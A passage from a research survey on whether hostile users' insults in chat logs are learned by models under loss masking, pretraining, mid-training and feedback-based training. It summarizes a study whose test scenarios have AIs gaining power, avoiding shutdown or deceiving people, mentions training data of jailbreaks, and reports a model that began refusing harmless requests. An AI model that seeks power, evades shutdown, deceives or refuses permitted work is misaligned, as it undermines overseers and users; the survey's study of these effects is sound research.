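In their canary study, Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They gave each of 64 invented customers a four-digit reference number, which the model had to include in its reply. The customer's message also contained the number in one version of the data, but had "[redacted]" in its place in the other. The loss covered only the reply, so the number was a target in both versions, and only the masked customer message differed.

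The researchers then hid the numbers and measured exposure. Models trained with visible numbers had a median exposure of 0.99 after 4 appearances of each number and 1.18 after 64, compared with 0.98 for models that had never seen the canaries. With redacted numbers, the median was 3.95 after 4 appearances, 8.90 after 8, and 13.29, the maximum, after 16.

The models trained with visible numbers had learned to copy. When the researchers put a different number in the customer's message, these models wrote the new number every time. Even after training on financial questions in which each visible number appeared 512 times, Qwen3-14B copied every number it was shown but had a median exposure of only 0.87 when the number was hidden. In a third task, rewriting emails, models trained on redacted codes wrote all 64 from memory after each had appeared 64 times, while models trained on visible codes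 wrote none.

The gradient helps explain the difference. If the model can't see the number, it gives each digit a probability of about 0.1 at first, so the gradient on the correct digit's score has a size of 0.9. If it can see the number and knows how to copy, it might give the correct digit a probability of 0.99, which makes the gradient 0.01, or 90 times smaller. Training can also reduce the remaining loss by making copying more reliable, which helps with every customer, so there is little need to link one number to one name. Two smaller Qwen models could copy all 256 test codes before fine-tuning. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a model that hadn't yet learned to copy might memorize visible codes too.

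They also tried inputs that determined the code but were hard to decode, such as the same number written in binary or as a list of fruits. Exposure for these inputs was generally between that for visible codes and that for redacted codes. Memorization therefore seems to depend on how easily the model can infer the reply from the preceding text.

#### Replies that quote an insult

When the assistant quotes a user's insult, the quoted words are training targets. The canary results suggest that training on such a reply would mostly teach the model to quote the user, because it can copy the words from the user's message. The training would do little to help the model reproduce that insult in other conversations. The same is probably true of a reasoning trace that paraphrases the insult, since models paraphrase easily.

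If the assistant makes up an insult, the model can't copy it, so training has to make the words themselves more likely. The analogy with codes is loose in either case, because "idiot" is a common word that the model knows from pretraining. The study also didn't test whether a habit of quoting insults could spread to other replies.

A developer could make matters worse by deleting the insult from the user's message but leaving it quoted in the reply. The model would then have to remember the insult, as it would a redacted code, because it could no longer copy it from the message. Splitting a long conversation into blocks, as Wang and colleagues did, can have the same effect if the insult and the reply that quotes it end up in different blocks.

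The number of repetitions needed for a model to memorize such a reply varies with the training conditions. With a constant learning rate, a redacted number that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 if all eight appearances came in the first fifth of training and 13.29 if they came in the last fifth. With a learning rate that fell during training, early appearances had the larger effect (8.76, against 1.32 for late ones). Four appearances were enough to reach the maximum exposure when the data also contained canaries that appeared more often.

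In all these experiments, the secret was part of the reply. The assistant in the hundred-token log never repeats the user's insults, and Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't test secrets that appear only in the masked text.

### Names that appear only in the input

Szep and colleagues studied that case using people's names. They fine-tuned models on three tasks: classifying synthetic financial documents, extracting findings from German pathology reports, and writing follow-up plans from German hospital discharge summaries. Names appeared in the inputs but not in the answers. After training, the researchers gave the model the text just before a name and checked whether it continued with that name. In a second test, they also supplied the name's first letter.

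The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 1B, counting repeated names each time.

| Documents | Names recovered before fine-tuning | Names recovered after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic financial documents | 3,402 | 3,601 |
| Pathology reports | 0 | 0 |
| Pathology reports, first letter supplied | 0 | 0 |
| Discharge summaries | 1 | 1 |
| Discharge summaries, first letter supplied | 25 | 91 |

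The increase for the financial documents is small, and the number of different names recovered fell slightly, from 1,758 to 1,720. The synthetic data also contained stock names like "John Doe", which a model can guess. The more striking jump, from 25 to 91, came from a single training run. Four more runs with different random seeds recovered between 29 and 36 names. Each of the five runs recovered 12 to 15 different names, compared with 15 before fine-tuning.

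Results for other models were just as mixed. On the discharge summaries with the first letter supplied, fine-tuning raised the count from 15 to 47 for Qwen3 1.7B but lowered it from 83 to 48 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90 to 70 for Gemma 3 12B.

Many of the matches counted in these tests are correct guesses. The hospital's records are private, so a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on them can only guess the names. Yet when the researchers used a different prompt and counted a match with any name in the records, the original Llama model produced 45,637 matches, compared with 46,186 for the fine-tuned model.

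The strongest sign of memorization was that fine-tuning made the model more confident about the names in the discharge summaries. But the researchers compared the original and fine-tuned models only on those names, not on names from summaries outside the training data, so the model may have learned how such documents use names in general. The model also produced far fewer correct postal codes after fine-tuning (30, down from 775), so fine-tuning changed which kinds of detail it wrote.

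#### Were the names masked?

The paper doesn't make clear whether the names counted toward the loss. Szep and colleagues explain in the appendix that they used Hugging Face's SFTTrainer, whose default mask depends on how the data is stored, but they don't describe a loss mask. When they write about "masking" names in the follow-up plans, they mean replacing the names with placeholders.

Names in the headers of the discharge summaries were among the most frequent in the data, but the model memorized them only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. This hints at a loss mask, because the model should have learned those names easily if they had been targets. A name's frequency also explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it, although repetition usually has a strong effect on memorization.

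The study is evidence about masked text only if its inputs were masked from the loss. If they were, it suggests that masked names have at most a small and inconsistent effect on what a model writes.

### Chat models that write users' questions

Other research uses user messages written by chat models themselves. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected 4 million requests that Llama-3-Instruct had written in the user's role, together with its replies. The requests were varied and realistic enough that a base model trained on this data did about as well on some tests as Meta's own chat version of that model.

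Xu and colleagues report that the method works even on models whose developers masked user messages. They suggest, but didn't test, that such models still learn which requests are likely, which they call an "implicit memorization of instruction distributions". In later turns the models sometimes stopped writing as the user, so the researchers added an instruction to keep them in the role.

The simulated users seem to have been mostly well-behaved. More than half of the requests in one set were for information, and a safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful. The low flag rate is only weak evidence about hostility, because such classifiers are built to find dangerous content and might not flag an insult like "you useless idiot".

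#### Close matches with the training data

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked in *Extracting alignment data in open models* whether such messages came from the training data. They used OLMo 2, whose developers have published the 939,344 question-and-answer pairs they used to fine-tune it. The researchers had the 13-billion-parameter version write a million conversations and searched for the training example closest to each.

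Few of the conversations matched a training example word for word. When Barbero and colleagues compared meanings instead, using a model that turns texts into vectors, they estimated at least ten times as many close matches. In one case, OLMo 2 wrote a multiple-choice math question that had the same problem and correct answer as a training example but four different wrong options. The two questions had a similarity of 0.986 by meaning and 0.699 by spelling.

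The model reproduced a particular problem, which is a closer match than a resemblance in style. However, the researchers compared whole conversations, so the scores also reflect the answers, which OLMo 2 was trained to write. The chat template's markers also made only a modest difference. The best match scored 0.892 on average when the model began in the user's role and 0.857 when it began from nothing, so much of the similarity doesn't depend on the model writing as a user.

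#### Did OLMo 2 mask user messages?

Barbero and colleagues write that developers "usually" mask the question, and they treat their results as a sign that models can memorize masked text. OLMo 2 was very probably trained with a mask, but the evidence is indirect. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the model, its developers followed the recipe from an earlier project, Tülu 3. The report's passage on fine-tuning describes the data but doesn't mention a mask.

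The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops OLMo, gives instructions for reproducing the model in *Supervised finetuning (SFT)*. The instructions use a code library called open-instruct. Wang and colleagues' 2023 study, the first to come out of that library, computed loss only on the assistant's words. The library could have changed since, and neither the report nor the instructions confirm that the model was trained with the mask.

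### Questions that became likelier in reinforcement learning

Barbero and colleagues found a more surprising case in Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained from a Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning. The training objective contains no term for predicting the question. But when the researchers had the model write questions, it reproduced some from its training data word for word, including one about dividing a polynomial.

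The researchers then calculated the probability of the model producing each training question before and after reinforcement learning. Many questions had become more likely, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁵, the model would still write the question only about once in 100,000 attempts from the same starting point.

A question with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ was also fairly predictable before reinforcement learning. If it were 30 tokens long, its average loss would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.38 nats per token. The user's 12-token opening message in the hundred-token log, at the 3.0 nats per token assumed earlier, has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. So reinforcement learning made already predictable text more predictable, which is easier to explain than learning an unfamiliar message from scratch.

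#### How training on a reply could teach the message

Barbero and colleagues don't know what caused the increase, but they suggest a mechanism that would apply to masked fine-tuning as well. Call the user's message Q and the reply A. A small training step on the reply changes the log-probability of the message by about

change in ln P(Q) ≈ η × [∇ ln P(A | Q) · ∇ ln P(Q)]

The first gradient, ∇ ln P(A | Q), is the direction to move the weights in to make the reply more likely, and the second is the same for the message. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, training on the reply also makes the message more likely.

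Suppose a model had only two weights, the reply's gradient was (2, 1) and the message's was (1, −1). The sum would be 2 − 1 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the message's log-probability would rise by 0.1, making it about 10% more likely. If the message's gradient were (−1, 1) instead, the message would become about 10% less likely.

The researchers call this explanation speculative and didn't measure the gradients. It is plausible for math, because a solution repeats much of the problem's notation and vocabulary. A hostile message and a civil reply have less in common, and learning to stay polite could even make insults less likely. The two gradients are probably more similar if the assistant is hostile too. If this mechanism is right, training on the calm replies in the hundred-token log would be a poor way to teach a model the user's insults.

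### Where the resemblance could come from

Text from earlier training stages is probably the main source of OLMo 2's close matches. Barbero and colleagues found that the model was much more likely to reproduce a fine-tuning example if the pretraining or mid-training data contained similar ones. Every token is normally a target in those stages, so the model could have learned to write the questions then. Fine-tuning may only have made it more likely to produce such questions when it plays a user. To test this, researchers could compare the probability of each question before and after fine-tuning, as Barbero and colleagues did for reinforcement learning.

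A general shift in what a model writes could also make its output resemble messages it was never trained to predict. Training on answers to thousands of math problems may make a model more likely to generate math problems in the same format, even if it has memorized none of them. This could explain why the training questions became more likely under Open-Reasoner-Zero. The published comparison covers only questions in the training data. If similar questions outside that data became more likely by the same amount, memorization would be a poor explanation.

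For many models, a simpler possible explanation is that they trained on user messages in a stage without a mask. Meta hasn't published the fine-tuning data for Llama-3-Instruct, and a chat model's realistic user messages might come from conversations that its developers included in mid-training. Barbero and colleagues note that developers increasingly add such data before fine-tuning. But an unmasked stage can't explain the rise in Open-Reasoner-Zero, because the researchers compared two models that differ only in reinforcement learning.

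A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies ran, would put a canary only in the user's message and train two copies of a model that differ only in the loss mask. Exposure could then measure how much of the message each copy had memorized, with codes that neither copy had seen as a control.

### How strong a barrier masking is

Masking user messages probably does a lot to prevent a model from repeating them word for word. Even when models were trained to produce a secret in the reply, they remembered almost nothing of it if they could copy it from the masked message. Names that appeared only in inputs had small, inconsistent effects. The clearest verbatim copies come from the reinforcement learning case, but the base model could already predict at least some of those questions fairly well.

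If a model did repeat a user's distinctive insult after masked fine-tuning, a developer should first look for a faulty mask, a reply that quotes the insult, or a copy of the log in the data from an earlier training stage. The sexual remark that Marks's friend traced to a user came from a model trained without a mask, and a mask would probably have prevented it.

Masking is less effective at preventing a model from imitating users' style, because chat models can write realistic user messages whether or not their fine-tuning rewarded it. Much of that ability must come from pretraining data, which also contains many insults. No one has tested whether masked fine-tuning on hostile logs would make a model's simulated users ruder. Even if it did, the model's own replies could stay as calm as the ones it was trained on.

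## What changes when every token is a prediction target

Pretraining normally has no mask, because the software treats each document as one run of text and doesn't record who wrote which part. If the hundred-token log were a web page in the pretraining data, the model would learn to predict both of the user's insults, and even a parting insult that nobody answered. The argument from masking doesn't cover this case, because its premise 1 is that logs of users' conversations reach a model only through supervised fine-tuning.

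### How conversations get onto the web

Millions of chatbot conversations are public, though companies keep most chat logs private. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) describes seven datasets that anyone can study. The largest version of WildChat has about 3.2 million conversations from free chatbot services whose users agreed to publication. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million from the Vicuna demonstration page and Chatbot Arena. The public conversations include those that Zeng and colleagues used to estimate the rate of mistreatment, so thousands of real hostile turns are available. For part of HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, paid workers were told to provoke the assistant into harmful replies.

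Some users publish their conversations through chatbot companies' share links. For a dataset called ShareChat, researchers collected about 143,000 such conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok. They found the links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and used an automated browser to load each page. A developer that crawls the web for training data could find the same pages, although a simple crawler might save a page without the conversation in it.

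Other conversations enter the training data as quotations in forum posts, bug reports and news articles. People probably quote strange or ugly exchanges more often than routine ones, so abuse may be overrepresented among the quoted conversations. The quotations also come with commentary, as in the articles about Roose and Sydney, and the model learns to predict both the quotation and the commentary.

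Filters can remove some of this text before training. WildChat's developers collected about 4.8 million conversations, then applied a toxicity filter and released the 3.2 million. Suh and Chang don't show that any developer has pretrained on the seven datasets. Some users' words probably reach pretraining through public logs, but nobody outside the companies can say how many.

### Conversations in mid-training

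Developers also add conversations to these stages on purpose, and the evidence for this is better. Hugging Face introduced instruction and reasoning datasets in the last 1.1 trillion tokens of SmolLM3's pretraining. In mid-training, it then trained the model on four passes over 35 billion tokens of reasoning examples in a chat template. Hugging Face mentions masking user turns only when it describes the fine-tuning that followed.

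*Olmo 3* describes a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens that included 1.1 billion from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and 5.0 billion from Flan, both listed as synthetic instruction data. Ai2 lists masking as one way its fine-tuning differed from pretraining, so the mid-training stage probably had no mask. The same conversations can therefore appear in one stage where the user's words are targets and in another where they are not.

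*Safety Mid-Training* applied the loss to every token, prompts included. It continued the training of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 base models on about 200 million tokens, made from a pool of 185,000 prompts. About half of the records were conversations in a chat template, each with a prompt, a reasoning trace and an answer. The others were plain documents that set out the goal of a request, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of answering. By default, a quarter of the prompts were unsafe, and many of those were jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safeguards. The models were therefore trained to write harmful requests as well as to refuse them.

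So premise 1 is false as a general rule about conversations, because developers do train on them without a mask before fine-tuning. These three cases don't show how much real abuse the training data includes. SmolLM3's data consisted of reasoning traces, and the unsafe prompts in *Safety Mid-Training* asked the assistant to cause harm without necessarily insulting it.

For a rough estimate, suppose a mix of 100 billion tokens contained 1.1 billion tokens of real logs, as much as *Olmo 3* took from Tülu 3. If users wrote 17% of those tokens, as in ShareGPT, and 0.9% of their tokens were in hostile turns, as Zeng and colleagues' estimate suggests, the mix would contain about 1.7 million hostile tokens, or 0.0017% of the total. Experiments on harmful training text usually use shares hundreds of times larger.

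### Predicting abuse and being disposed to it

When a model trains on the hundred-token log without a mask, at least two probabilities change:

p(insult | the user's marker, earlier messages)

p(insult | the assistant's marker, earlier messages)

When a user insults the assistant and the assistant replies civilly, training on every token makes insults more likely after the user's marker and less likely after the assistant's marker. The second effect also occurs when the user's turns are masked. The model learns to predict that people will insult assistants and that assistants will stay civil. What it learns about people becomes a disposition of the assistant only if it changes what the model writes in the assistant's turn.

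*Safety Mid-Training* shows that a model can learn to predict malicious users without learning to comply with them. The answers in its training data were refusals or safe alternatives, and the models learned to answer the same way. Before any fine-tuning, the share of harmful requests and jailbreaks that got a harmful answer fell from 30.4% to 8.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 34.1% to 6.6% for the 4-billion one and from 25.4% to 4.9% for the 8-billion one. When every prompt in the training data was unsafe, the rate for the 4-billion model fell to zero, but the model also began refusing many harmless requests.

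The developers also used the same reasoning data at two stages of training the 4-billion model. When they used it as ordinary fine-tuning data, with the prompts masked, the rate of harmful answers was 22.8%, no better than with standard fine-tuning. When they used it as mid-training data, with loss on every token, the rate fell to 7.5%. Because both the stage of training and the mask changed, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the loss on users' words.

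An expectation about users can still affect how an assistant treats them. Kumar and colleagues' models became suspicious of users after training on documents about exploitative users, and Chatterjee and colleagues found that training on prompts alone often made models follow instructions better. A model that has learned to expect insults might write more guarded replies before anyone insults it. *Safety Mid-Training* doesn't rule this out, since it measured refusals and ability but not the assistant's manner.

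### Models trained only on users' words

Some researchers want a model to write like a user, so that they can test or train assistants without recruiting people. They reverse the usual mask so that only the user's words are targets. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this at Microsoft with 343,951 conversations from WildChat. They gave Llama 3 8B, a base model, a short summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far, and trained it to write the user's next message or end the conversation. They called the result UserLM-8b.

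Training on users' words made them much easier to predict. On messages from people whose conversations were not in the training data, Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 26.2 when it had no summary of the user's goal. That is about 3.3 nats per token, close to the 3.0 assumed for the hundred-token log. UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 5.6, or about 1.7 nats per token. A tester checking whether somebody forgot the mask would look for a drop of that size.

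The usual alternative is to ask an assistant model to play the user. Naous and colleagues compared the two approaches with each other and, where they could, with real people.

| Measure | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| AI-text detector's confidence that a human wrote the message | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Stays in the user's role | 39% | 94% | not measured |
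| Keeps to the original request | 71% | 95% | not measured |
| Score of GPT-4o as the assistant on math and coding tasks | 75% | 57% | not measured |

To test whether the simulated user stayed in role, it asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o usually tried to answer instead of continuing to act as the user. To test whether the simulated user kept to its request, the assistant suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o was more likely than UserLM-8b to go along. UserLM-8b repeated itself more, left out optional details and added its own demands, which made the assistant's job harder. Assistant models simulate polite, orderly users because they were trained as assistants.

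None of these measures covers hostility. Naous and colleagues warn that UserLM-8b may be more prone to toxic language than an ordinary chat model because it comes from a base model without safety training, but they didn't count the insults it wrote.

Suh and Chang's results make it plausible that a user model would pick up the rudeness in its data. They trained user models on different datasets, gave them the same goals and had them talk to the same assistant. A classifier trained only on real conversations then predicted which of two datasets each user model came from, with 59% to 75% accuracy across ten pairs, compared with 50% by chance. In their samples, 10.4% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations involved adult or illicit material, compared with 1.8% in ShareGPT. The users a model learns to imitate therefore depend on which logs its developers chose and how they filtered them.

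#### From simulated users to assistants

Learning to write as a user doesn't by itself make a model behave like one when it acts as an assistant, but the model can still influence an assistant trained in conversation with it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tested this by using reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, while other models graded the conversations. One simulated user was a chat model instructed to play a person, and another was the same model after fine-tuning on users' messages from WildChat.

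In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant that had practiced on the fine-tuned user over the original assistant 58% of the time, and over the one that had practiced on the role-playing model 57% of the time. The assistant that had practiced on the role-playing model beat the original only 51% of the time, which is no clear improvement. The researchers attribute the difference to realism. Real users phrase things confusingly, skip steps and express frustration, while role-playing models are predictable and cooperative. The advantage of practicing on the fine-tuned user also grew later in a conversation, when that user's follow-ups became harder to handle.

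This is a second way user turns can influence the assistant even though its loss masks them. If a user model learned to insult assistants, an assistant trained against it would have to deal with insults, and the graders' scores would determine which responses it learned. Good graders would probably reward patience, so the users' bad behavior could make the assistant more patient. The study didn't separate hostile simulated users from friendly ones.

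### Transcripts that lose their speaker labels

A user's insult stays separate from the assistant's behavior only if the model can identify the speaker. A chat template makes this easy. Web pages identify speakers less reliably, because copying a conversation into a forum post or extracting the text from a page can remove the names or colors that distinguished them.

Without labels, the model has to guess who speaks next, and its prediction becomes a blend:

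p(insult) = P(user next) × p(insult | user) + P(assistant next) × p(insult | assistant)

Suppose that users in a set of transcripts open 1% of their turns with an insult and assistants never do. If each turn is labeled with its speaker, the best prediction for an insult is 1% at the start of a user turn and zero at the start of an assistant turn. Without labels, if either speaker is equally likely to come next, the best prediction is 0.5% at the start of every turn, including the assistant's. If the previous message makes it 95% likely that the assistant comes next, the best prediction is 0.05%.

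Conversations contain good clues for this guess. Speakers usually take turns, and a question tends to come before an answer. Judging by the detector's scores in the table, users and assistants write differently, so the model can often identify a speaker within a few words. Writing style helps less with the first word of a turn, and the model could easily guess wrong when the user sends several messages in a row.

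Losing the labels therefore makes the roles less distinct but doesn't erase them. A deployed chatbot has a marker at the start of its turn, and its fine-tuning will have paired that marker with many civil replies. Unlabeled transcripts would matter most where a model has had little of that training, as in a base model, or where an application leaves out the marker. Even clear labels don't guarantee that the roles stay separate. GPT-4o was explicitly instructed to be the user and still slipped into the assistant role, in which it had the most training.

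### When the abuser is also an "AI"

In other documents the insults come from the AI. A news article may quote a chatbot that threatened a journalist, a story may feature a cruel robot, and a log may record one AI agent berating another. The abuser in these documents is labeled an AI, as the assistant later will be. The model learns to predict what an "AI" does, and it can then act the same way when it answers as an AI assistant.

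Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this mechanism in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion tokens in mid-training. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well. They then gave each model a situation and two actions to choose between. The misaligned action would typically help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or deceive people.

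| Training data | Misaligned choices, topics the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AIs can therefore change how a model itself behaves. The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, which added six points on the topics they covered and nothing on other topics. This may be because ordinary web text already contains many examples of badly behaved AIs.

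The models then went through supervised fine-tuning and a further stage of training on preferred and rejected answers. Given a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model with bad examples did better than the ordinary one. But the timing seems to matter, because Tice and colleagues found that adding bad examples only near the end of base training could leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

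The documents in this experiment were invented research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts and science fiction, not chat logs. The researchers used roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for every test situation. The documents described an AI's decision and explained why it rejected the alternative, which a chat log seldom does. The wrongdoer was the AI, which typically deceived or sought power, so the researchers did not train a model on users who insulted an AI. The tests were multiple-choice questions, and the researchers did not repeat their runs because pretraining is expensive.

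The study therefore gives good evidence for concern about documents in which an AI is the abuser, but only weak evidence about ordinary hostile logs. In the hundred-token log, the assistant character receives the insults and stays calm. If the same mechanism applies, the model should learn from this log that AIs are patient.

Commentary around a transcript may also change what a model learns from it. The mid-training documents of O'Brien and colleagues typically contained a user's question and an AI assistant's harmful answer under plain headings, followed by a note in which a researcher explained that the answer belonged to a special mode, named by the new marker, and that the assistant would normally behave well. The researchers used the ordinary pretraining loss, so the model learned to predict the user's question as well as the answer and the note. Even when the documents were about other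 kinds of misconduct, such as deception or helping sadistic users, the models were later less likely to give risky advice outside that mode. A page that quotes an abusive chatbot and condemns it might similarly teach something different from the bare transcript, though a few such pages would have far less effect than these documents, which themselves only partly worked.

### Toxic text with and without the loss

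Wang and colleagues compare the two regimes most directly in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They wanted a model that could recognize toxic text, for example to moderate a forum, without learning to write it. Their method, SLUNG, keeps toxic passages in the text the model reads but changes the loss on them.

The researchers started from a late checkpoint of OLMo 1B, whose developers had carefully filtered its pretraining data for toxicity. They then repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its training, but replaced some of the original documents with Reddit documents that had failed that filter. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity. Of the 212 million Reddit tokens, about 97 million were not toxic, 81 million were possibly toxic and 34 million were definitely toxic. The versions of the model differed in how training handled each group.

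| Version | Not toxic | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | absent | absent | absent |
| Harmless Reddit text only | target | absent | absent |
| Everything a target | target | target | target |
| Masked | target | masked | masked |
| Penalized | target | target | penalized |

The penalty on a definitely toxic token was −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave it. The penalty rises from 0.05 nats when p is 0.05 to 2.3 nats when p is 0.9, so training pushes the token's probability down, whereas a mask pushes it neither up nor down.

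Wang and colleagues measured how toxic the models' writing was by having the models continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the results with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. They measured how well the models recognized toxicity by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activity and checking how well it separated toxic comments from harmless ones. They trained each version three times with different data orders and documents.

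The model trained with loss on every token wrote significantly more toxic text than any other model. The original model wrote the least of it but was worst at recognizing toxicity, and adding only harmless Reddit text did not improve its recognition. The masked and penalized models recognized toxic comments better than the model trained to predict them, and their toxic writing did not increase as sharply.

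Wang and colleagues then gave all the models ordinary fine-tuning on 150,000 examples of instructions and answers. Every version became better at recognizing toxicity, but the masked and penalized models still offered the best combinations of the two abilities. No other version beat either of them on one without doing worse on the other.

#### How well the mask held

In a smaller set of runs, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens out of a billion. With more toxic text, the models got better at recognizing toxicity, whether or not that text was masked. They also produced more toxic writing, and masking made this increase much smaller but didn't eliminate it. The classifier may have missed some toxic sentences and left them unmasked, or the sentences around the masked ones may have taught the models a harsher style. These runs used only one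 random seed, so the size of the remaining effect is uncertain.

The penalty on toxic words apparently made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary conversation, but the mask did not. On harmless Reddit text, the penalized model had a perplexity of 17.9, compared with 17.1 for the masked model and 17.2 for the model trained only on harmless Reddit text. On text from OLMo's usual training data, all the versions scored about the same.

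In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors, with or without loss on the authors' names, and then asked questions that included the names. The model trained with loss on every token used an author's name in 34.3% of its answers and got 28.2% of answers fully right. The masked model used a name in only 4.1% of its answers, usually writing "he" or "she" instead. It still learned about the authors, getting 20.8% of answers fully right, compared with 3.5% for the original model. The original model used names in 57.5% of its answers, mostly by copying them from the question, so training with the mask made the model use names less often than before. The text that counted toward the loss often continued without a name, and the model seems to have learned to write that way.

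#### From Reddit to chat logs

These experiments support premise 3 fairly well. Masking toxic words greatly reduced how much a model learned to write them, even in a stage where developers normally use no mask. The results also show the harm that can follow if premise 1 fails. Without the mask, possibly and definitely toxic sentences totaling about 3% of a short final stretch of training made a small model's writing clearly worse.

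A chat log with a hostile user differs from the Reddit data in three ways. The Reddit mask depended on the meaning of each sentence, so a harmless remark by an abusive commenter was still a target, whereas a chat mask would cover everything the user wrote. Reddit threads also have no assistant whose civil replies show the model a different way to speak. And the estimate above suggests that hostile turns would probably make up a far smaller share of a real training mix. All three are reasons to expect unmasked chat logs to do less harm to an assistant, though they may not have less effect on how the model writes as a user.

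None of the studies by Wang and colleagues, by Tice and colleagues, or of simulated users compared matched models trained on hostile chat logs with and without a mask. Such a comparison would have to count insults in the user's turns separately from those in the assistant's. Wang and colleagues tested for toxic writing by having a model continue a passage that belonged to neither role. On a test like that, a model that had only learned how people talk to chatbots could look as toxic as one that had learned to insult its users.

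## Other ways hostile messages enter training

Hostile messages can also affect training because developers use logs for more than computing the loss. They may use a user's message to decide whether to keep the assistant's reply in the training data, write a better reply because of it, or count it as evidence that the reply was bad. Each of these can change the weights even if masking means no user token is a prediction target.

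### Choosing which conversations to keep

Let sᵢ be 1 if the developer keeps conversation i and 0 if not. The total loss is then

loss = Σ sᵢ × (masked loss on conversation i)

The mask stops the user's words from being targets in the second factor, but sᵢ can depend on anything in the log, including an insult. If a filter drops every conversation that contains the word "idiot", it removes the whole hundred-token log, including the assistant's 70 tokens. The model is then not trained on that example of a calm reply to abuse.

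A filter can also change which replies to abuse the model learns, even when the loss mask works correctly. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 hostile logs, and the assistant stays calm in 800 and grovels in 200. Users send an approving message after 2% of the calm replies and 10% of the groveling ones. If the developer keeps only the logs with approving messages, 16 calm replies and 20 groveling ones remain, so the share of groveling rises from 20% to 56%.

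Complaints can also get a conversation into a dataset. According to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), WildFeedback was built from about 3% of the conversations in WildChat, selected for signs of feedback such as dissatisfaction or requests for corrections. A conversation in which an angry user makes a specific complaint could easily pass this filter.

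Fine-tuning on such logs in the usual way can make a model worse, because it teaches the model to write the kind of replies that users complained about. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B this way, its score on a newer version of AlpacaEval fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. At least part of the drop is due to weak replies, since older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote some of them. Developers who want to use these conversations therefore have a reason to replace the replies or train against them.

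### Keeping the message and replacing the reply

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes WildLlamaChat, a dataset that researchers at Meta made from WildChat conversations. They kept only the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write new replies, because they were training a Llama model and didn't want it to learn from GPT's replies.

In one version of the method, the model then wrote 64 candidate replies to each selected prompt. A reward model scored the replies, and training made the highest-scoring reply more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. The user's message served only as context.

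If a developer did this with the hundred-token log, they would keep the user's 30 tokens and replace the assistant's 70. The insults could still affect the weights, as any masked message with a reply can, but the model would learn to answer them as a newer model does. The new replies might also fit the conversation badly. In the second message, the user complains that the formula still fails, even if the new first reply has fixed it. A model trained on the result could learn to apologize for mistakes it hasn't made.

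Developers can reuse prompts in reinforcement learning too, where training sometimes makes the prompts themselves more likely, as it did for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

#### Complaints that shape a new reply

A complaint can also influence what the new reply says. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) collected requests whose answers had drawn negative feedback. They gave GPT-4o-mini the request, the original answer and the user's complaint, and asked for a better answer. They then fine-tuned smaller models to give that answer to the original request. The complaint affected the words these models learned to write, although it was neither a target nor context in their training.

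The results were mixed. After training on WildChat requests with answers that took the complaint into account, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. It scored 6.38 when trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the complaint. On WildBench, which has harder requests from real users, the model scored 23.4 with the answers that took the complaint into account and 28.0 with the others. Its WildBench score before any of this training was 26.0.

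Jin and colleagues also rewrote replies in light of users' follow-ups, and trained their model to prefer the rewrite to the original. They found that some follow-ups were harmful or contradicted the user's earlier request. The model's score on a test based on real users' conversations rose by 23.4 points when they used a reward model to filter out bad examples, but by only 2.5 points without the filter.

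### How a complaint can lower the probability of a reply

Suppose that after the second reply in the hundred-token log, the user writes "wrong again, you useless thing" and leaves. Under ordinary next-token prediction with user messages masked, this message has no effect on the weights because no reply follows it. A method that learns from users' reactions can give it a large effect.

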